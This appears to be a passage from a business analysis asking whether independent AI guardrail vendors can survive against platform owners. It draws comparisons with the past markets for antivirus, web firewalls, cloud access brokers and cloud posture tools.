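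If guardrails were controlled through identity systems, companies such as Okta and CyberArk would benefit, because they manage which people and software can open each system. According to the unofficial notes, Gartner predicts that by 2027 more than 70% of identity providers for AI agents will consider how sensitive the data is when they grant access. These access controls would enforce many rules about who may receive a document, but they wouldn't stop an agent from making a misleading promise to a customer. Companies would still need some check on what agents say, though they might spend less on it.

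Microsoft is in a strong position in all three cases because it sells agent platforms, identity software and cloud services that include a gateway. Even a customer who chooses a rival's guard for Copilot Studio has to register the connection in Entra, Microsoft's identity system.

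## What antivirus, web firewalls and cloud security suggest

Microsoft held a similarly strong position in 2009, when most home computers ran Windows and it began giving away antivirus software. Some observers expected independent antivirus companies to disappear. CrowdStrike, which protects computers running Windows and other systems, was founded two years later and is now one of the largest security companies. Antivirus and three later markets provide some evidence about when a specialist can survive alongside a platform owner.

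### Antivirus software

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer and stops them. Symantec and McAfee were selling it long before Microsoft entered the market. Microsoft's paid subscription, Windows Live OneCare, failed to catch on, and in September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with a free product, Security Essentials. *Microsoft Offers Free Security Essentials* (McDougall, 2009) suggested that the free product could hurt sales at Symantec and McAfee. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft steps into free AV market* (2009) reported reactions ranging from predictions of the industry's end to complaints that the product was pointless.

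Microsoft at first offered Security Essentials only for home use and steered businesses towards its Forefront Client Security product, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Security Essentials Provides Free Antimalware* (2009). A year later, Microsoft let small businesses install Security Essentials on up to 10 computers (CDRinfo's *Microsoft Security Essentials Now Available For Small Businesses For Free*).

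Windows 8 included antivirus software from its launch in 2012, but the software switched on only if the computer had no other antivirus product, according to Infopackets' *Windows 8*. Symantec argued that Microsoft wanted to protect people who never installed security software, since nearly a quarter of Windows 7 machines had none. Symantec had an interest in playing down the threat from Microsoft, but its explanation is consistent with Microsoft's software staying off when a rival product was installed.

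CrowdStrike, founded in 2011 (Sci-Tech Today, *CrowdStrike Q2 FY2027 Earnings*), sold mainly to businesses. Its annual recurring revenue grew from $4.92 billion in October 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025) to $6.26 billion a year later (secwatch.observer, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*, 2026). This growth shows that a newcomer could build a very large security business on other companies' operating systems. It isn't evidence that people will pay for something they can get free, because most of CrowdStrike's customers were probably too large to use Security Essentials. Open-source scanners had a smaller role, and the best known, ClamAV, is used mostly on mail servers.

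CrowdStrike is now a large buyer itself. Besides buying guardrail startups, it agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler, which secures the connections between employees and the applications they use. The $43.9 billion price is a record for a cybersecurity acquisition, according to Reuters figures in The Paypers' *CrowdStrike to buy Zscaler in all-stock deal*. According to 24/7 Wall St., chief executive George Kurtz said that Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for securing AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year. That is less than 2% of the company's total, and Falcon Guardian does much more than check messages.

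### What the test laboratories did

Antivirus buyers regularly got results from outside tests, which guardrail buyers mostly lack. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tested more than two dozen consumer products and published results every two months. Microsoft's free product, Security Essentials, was one of three that failed certification for November and December 2012, according to Owano (2013), in *Microsoft Security Essentials misses AV-Test Certified status*. In the June 2013 results from AV-TEST (2013), it scored 0 for protection, while Kaspersky, Bitdefender and F-Secure each scored the maximum of 6. The following month, a London laboratory found that it blocked only 57% of attacks and ranked it last of nine products, according to Redmondmag's *Security Essentials Fails Antivirus Test* (2013).

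Holly Stewart, a senior manager at Microsoft's malware protection centre, called the product a "baseline" that would "always be on the bottom" of such tests, according to How-To Geek. Ask Leo!'s *Do I Need to Stop Using Microsoft Security Essentials* quotes her giving another reason for the low scores. Microsoft had decided that staff who used to try to predict what the laboratories would test should work instead on the threats its customers faced.

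If other companies still made such predictions, their high scores partly measured how well they knew the tests. The same problem arises when a guard model scores highest on its own developer's data.

The gap also closed. Tom's Guide's *Free Microsoft Antivirus Software Finally Does Good Job* reports that Microsoft's free product came close to the top in a later round of AV-TEST results. A specialist that relied on Microsoft's poor detection would have had an advantage for only a few years.

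Testing laboratories have their own commercial ties. A report by AV-Comparatives (2017) on products tested in September 2013 is labelled "Commissioned by Microsoft", and Microsoft set the condition for including products. Microsoft's funding doesn't make the results wrong, but readers should know about it.

One antivirus test could serve every buyer because a program that steals passwords is malicious on anybody's computer. In the talk *Beyond Testing*, AV-TEST's chief executive said the laboratory had 150 million samples of malicious software and 120 million clean files (Marx, 2013). By the 3 ÷ n rule of thumb, a product that raised no alarm on 120 million clean files would probably have a false positive rate below one in 40 million. The online shop has only 3,000 hidden harmless replies, so a guard that raised no alarm on them would probably have a rate below one in 1,000.

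A laboratory could build a similar collection of prompt injections, because most companies want to block the same ones, but it would need the shop's help to collect violations of the shop's refund rule. It could still borrow an idea from the "Microsoft as Baseline" section of Marx's talk and report how much a paid guard catches beyond the model provider's own filter. Buyers could then see whether the extra product is worth its price.

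### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as a search query with hidden commands for the site's database. Companies were selling them by the late 1990s. The free alternative, ModSecurity, began as a hobby in 2002, and its creator worked on it full-time from 2004, according to Ristic (2010), in *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)*. The project itself claims to be the most widely deployed engine of its kind, protecting tens of millions of domains (OWASP ModSecurity, 2024).

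ModSecurity applies rules supplied to it, much as a custom-policy guard applies a policy. The best-known free set is the OWASP Core Rule Set, which volunteers maintain. It covers attacks that threaten almost any website, so thousands of companies can use the same rules with small changes.

The companies and projects behind web server software mostly left this market to others. NGINX, which belongs to F5, was an exception and sold a ModSecurity module for about five years. Trustwave, the security company that owned ModSecurity, announced in August 2021 that it would end support in 2024. OWASP offered that autumn to take over, but the two sides couldn't agree at first, according to OWASP Core Rule Set's *Talking about ModSecurity and the new Coraza WAF* (2021). The same article introduced Coraza, a new engine that could run the same rules.

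Trustwave and OWASP reached an agreement only in January 2024, and OWASP then had to find developers to continue the work (OWASP Core Rule Set's *Welcome the newest addition to the OWASP family* (2024)). By then F5 NGINX had decided to end its module on 31 March 2024, partly because of Trustwave's withdrawal. The open licence kept the code available, as it did with LLM Guard, but F5's paying customers had to find another product. Some could buy ModSecurity support from companies such as Atomicorp.

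Much of the web firewall business moved to content-delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers close to their visitors. Akamai and Cloudflare already received their customers' traffic, so they could inspect it without anyone installing a firewall. Cloudflare offers its own version of the Core Rule Set, and it later built guardrails from Llama Guard in much the same way. These companies sell firewalls together with many other services, so it is hard to tell how much the firewalls earn.

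This history is discouraging for a company that sells only a guard model. A capable engine and good rules were free, and companies that already carried the traffic were well placed to charge for using them. AI gateways are in a similar position now. But free software didn't make all the paid products equally good. In SecureIQLab's 2026 test, 12 cloud firewalls varied widely in how many attacks they stopped.

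### Cloud access security brokers

As companies moved their files to online services such as Office 365 and Salesforce, they could no longer see what employees did there. A cloud access security broker is software that enforces a company's own security policies on such services, as CRN's *Microsoft Acquires Security Startup Adallom, Adds All-Important Policy Enforcement Technology* explains. It can detect when somebody downloads the whole customer database on a Friday afternoon, to use an example from Forrester's *Microsoft Acquires Cloud Access Security Intelligence vendor Adallom*.

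Startups sold these products first. Skyhigh Networks, founded in 2011, had raised more than $106 million by the time McAfee agreed to buy it, according to RCR Wireless News' *McAfee announces intent to purchase Skyhigh Networks* (2017). McAfee's chief executive credited Skyhigh with pioneering the category, according to Help Net Security's *McAfee acquires Skyhigh Networks*, but he was praising a company McAfee was buying. Open-source projects played little part in this market.

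Larger companies bought most of the leading brokers within about two years. Microsoft didn't disclose what it paid for Adallom, and *Microsoft finalizes Adallom deal at last* (Darrow, 2015) reports that sources disagreed about the price. Dark Reading's *Cisco boosts cloud security capabilities with CloudLock buy* (2016) gives the price of CloudLock. McAfee's payment for Skyhigh is undisclosed, so the figure below uses the estimate in Forrester's *McAfee acquires CSG / CASB vendor SkyHigh Networks* of seven to nine times Skyhigh's yearly revenue. Netskope's value at its stock market listing comes from Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity Firm Netskope Raises $908.2 Million in US IPO* (2025).

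| Broker | What happened | Price or value |
|---|---|---|
| Adallom | Microsoft bought it, September 2015 | $250 million, possibly rising to $320 million (reported) |
| CloudLock | Cisco agreed to buy it, June 2016 | $293 million |
| Skyhigh Networks | McAfee agreed to buy it, November 2017 | $300–400 million (estimate) |
| Netskope | Stayed independent and listed its shares, September 2025 | About $7.3 billion |

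Symantec also bought Blue Coat for $4.6 billion in 2016, partly for its cloud security, according to Redmondmag's *McAfee To Acquire Leading CASB Provider Skyhigh Networks* (2017). Blue Coat sold much more than brokers, so its price isn't comparable with the others. The prices of the three smaller deals, not adjusted for inflation, are in the same range as those reported for the guardrail makers Lakera and Prompt Security in 2025.

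Netskope took 13 years and a great deal of investors' money to go public. Its offer price valued the company at slightly less than investors had in 2021, according to Morningstar's *Netskope’s Listing, an Increasing Rarity in Cybersecurity, Sees Gains on First Day*. Jai Das, whose firm had invested in Netskope, said in the article that a decade earlier a company could list with $100 million in recurring revenue, but that the bar is now much higher. For the year to January 2026, Netskope (2026) reported an operating loss of $652.6 million on revenue of $709 million, but also its first full year of positive free cash flow, meaning more cash came in than went out.

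Netskope was worth about $15 billion on 3 December 2026 after strong results, according to International Business Times' *Netskope Stock Rockets Nearly 30% to 52-Week High*. Part of the demand came from Skylight, a suite that applies guardrails to AI applications and restricts what agents may do. About 20% of Netskope's 100 largest deals in the latest quarter included Skylight, and Netskope charges for each prompt and response, according to MarketBeat's *What Netskope (NTSK) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Netskope doesn't disclose Skylight's revenue. Netskope, the most successful independent broker, is therefore now another large competitor for guardrail startups.

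### Cloud posture tools and Wiz

A cloud posture tool checks a company's cloud accounts for dangerous settings, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open. Evident.io and RedLock were early sellers, and Palo Alto Networks bought both in 2018. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered their own checks, and free tools such as Prowler covered many of the same settings.

Wiz entered this crowded market in 2020. Its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, had co-founded Adallom, the broker that Microsoft bought (nwInnovation, *Microsoft Acquires Adallom*, 2015). Wiz showed customers the risks in several clouds together, which mattered to companies that ran one application on Amazon and another on Microsoft. Its annual recurring revenue reportedly passed $1 billion in 2025 (Çıtak, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*, 2026).

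*Wiz founders' bold bet* (Associated Press, 2025) describes how Wiz turned down Google's first offer and later accepted one that was $9 billion higher. Google (2025) announced the $32 billion deal that March and said it would help customers use several clouds. The price was 100 times the highest figure reported for Adallom and about 32 times Wiz's $1 billion in recurring revenue, a far higher multiple than Forrester estimated for Skyhigh.

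The sale took a year to complete. Competition authorities in the United States, the EU and elsewhere cleared it without conditions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice by the law firm that advised Google. Google promised to keep supporting customers on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds (CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition*). Google may well keep that promise, since those customers are a large part of what it bought. Even so, Wiz was independent for only about six years.

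### Which conditions helped, and whether guardrails meet them

These histories suggest that independent suppliers do better when their customers use several platforms, when their products improve with more threat data, and when the platform owner has little reason to compete hard. The entries in the table are judgments rather than measurements.

| Market | Several platforms to cover | Threat data improves with scale | Platform owner has weak incentives |
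|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Partly, since most home computers ran Windows | Yes | Yes at first, less so later |
| Web firewalls | Yes, several kinds of web server | Yes | Yes for server software, no for delivery networks |
| Cloud access brokers | Yes, many online services | Partly | Partly, since Microsoft bought its own |
| Cloud posture tools | Yes, several clouds | Partly | Yes for checking rival clouds |
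| Guardrails | Yes, several models and agent platforms | Yes for attacks, much less for company rules | No for shared harms, yes for company rules |

Covering several platforms made specialists valuable, but it didn't keep them independent. Forrester attributed Microsoft's purchase of Adallom partly to cloud providers' need to secure more than their own infrastructure, and Google gave a similar reason for buying Wiz. A platform owner without a cross-platform product can buy one. In guardrails it may not need to, because Amazon and Google already sell guards that check text from models hosted elsewhere.

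A guard also depends more on platform owners than Wiz did. A posture tool such as Wiz can spend an hour reading a company's settings and still be useful, but a third-party guard for Copilot Studio has one second to answer, and Microsoft decides what information it receives.

The advantage of scale is easy to calculate for a known kind of attack. Suppose a new attack reaches each customer on a given day with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that a supplier with n customers sees it that day is

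1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A supplier with 100 customers has about a 10% chance of seeing the attack, and one with 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. The larger supplier can then protect its other customers before the attack reaches them. CrowdStrike makes this case for buying Zscaler. According to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026), CrowdStrike's platform generates trillions of events a day, Zscaler handles more than 750 billion transactions, and CrowdStrike plans to train its security models on both. Nobody has measured the benefit yet, because the companies are still separate.

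For guardrails, this advantage probably helps large companies more than specialists. OpenAI sees attacks on its models across all its customers, and CrowdStrike has far more customers than a startup. Scale also helps less with the shop's refund rule, because other customers' data won't contain violations of it. A supplier might still benefit from training a model on its customers' varied policies, as DynaGuard was trained on thousands of invented ones, but companies may refuse to share policies and blocked messages for training.

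Guardrail specialists have their best chance where model providers have little incentive to compete. Microsoft offered free antivirus to protect neglected home computers, and a basic product was enough for that. Model providers have stronger reasons to stop harms common to many customers, but little reason to enforce one shop's refund rule. That could change if businesses refuse to let agents handle payments without a way to enforce such rules, because providers would lose agent sales. Their guardrails could then improve, as Microsoft's antivirus did after ranking near the bottom in tests.

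The successful independents also sold much more than their first product. According to MarketBeat, 61% of Netskope's customers use at least four of its products, and CrowdStrike is adding network security to the many products it already sells. Nothing in these four markets suggests that a company could grow as large by selling only a guard model.

### Where the comparison fails

Antivirus and web firewalls mostly look for things that are harmful everywhere. A guardrail also has to determine what a sentence means and whether the company's policy allows it. For example, if a shop must inspect a returned kettle before promising a refund, its agent can say "You'll have your money by Friday" only after the inspection. Even a large collection of bad sentences isn't enough to determine whether that reply is allowed, because it depends on whether the inspection has happened.

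Cloud access brokers are the closest match to configurable guardrails because they enforced each customer's own policies. But those policies often concerned recorded facts that code can check, such as who opened a file and where they sent it. Larger companies bought the brokers, with Netskope as the exception, so if brokers are the best guide, larger companies will probably buy the specialised guard-model companies too. However, permission rules can take over the part of a guardrail's work that most resembles what brokers did.

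The models that guardrails protect also change much faster than Windows did. Windows 8 came three years after Windows 7, while model developers release new versions every few months. A guard tuned to one model's typical mistakes may be out of date before a large company has finished testing it. Frequent changes could help an independent supplier, since a company that keeps switching models might value a guard that stays the same. But newer models could also break so few rules that companies no longer need a guard. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o without any guardrail.

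A model provider can also retrain the model that a guard protects. It can teach the model to ignore hostile instructions and follow a customer's rules more closely, which leaves fewer violations for the guard to catch. Antivirus companies did not face this risk, because Microsoft could repair flaws in Windows but computers still had to run whatever programs their users installed, including malicious ones.

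Web firewalls give some reason to doubt that better models will make guards unnecessary. Companies bought firewalls even though they could fix the flaws in their own websites, because repairs take time and nobody finds every flaw. Retraining a model is also a poor way to enforce a rule that only one company has. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a provider can improve a model for all its customers at once, while each website owner had to repair its own code.

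Earlier specialists had to beat other security products, but a guard model also has to beat the general-purpose models that its customers already pay for. Those models improve without the guard supplier's help.

### Why four cases cannot give a probability

The success rate in these four markets is a poor guide to how independents will do in guardrails. If two of the four count as wins for independents, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%, even if the four had been picked at random from all security markets. They were not picked at random, because CrowdStrike, Netskope and Wiz are well known for having succeeded, and there is much less to read about startups that failed in the same years.

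There are also many possible cases to choose from. Before a rush of deals in late November 2017, about two security companies a week had been sold that year, according to 451 Research's *Cybersecurity turns into a busy bazaar* (2017). The cases discussed here also overlap, since Microsoft appears in two of them and Rappaport co-founded both Adallom and Wiz.

The count also depends on the date. Wiz was independent at the start of March 2026 and belonged to Google by the middle of the month. Netskope's shares fell as low as $7.67 in the year to December 2026, about 60% below the $19 that investors paid at the listing. At that price, the company might have looked like a warning against staying independent, but by December the shares had reached $36.
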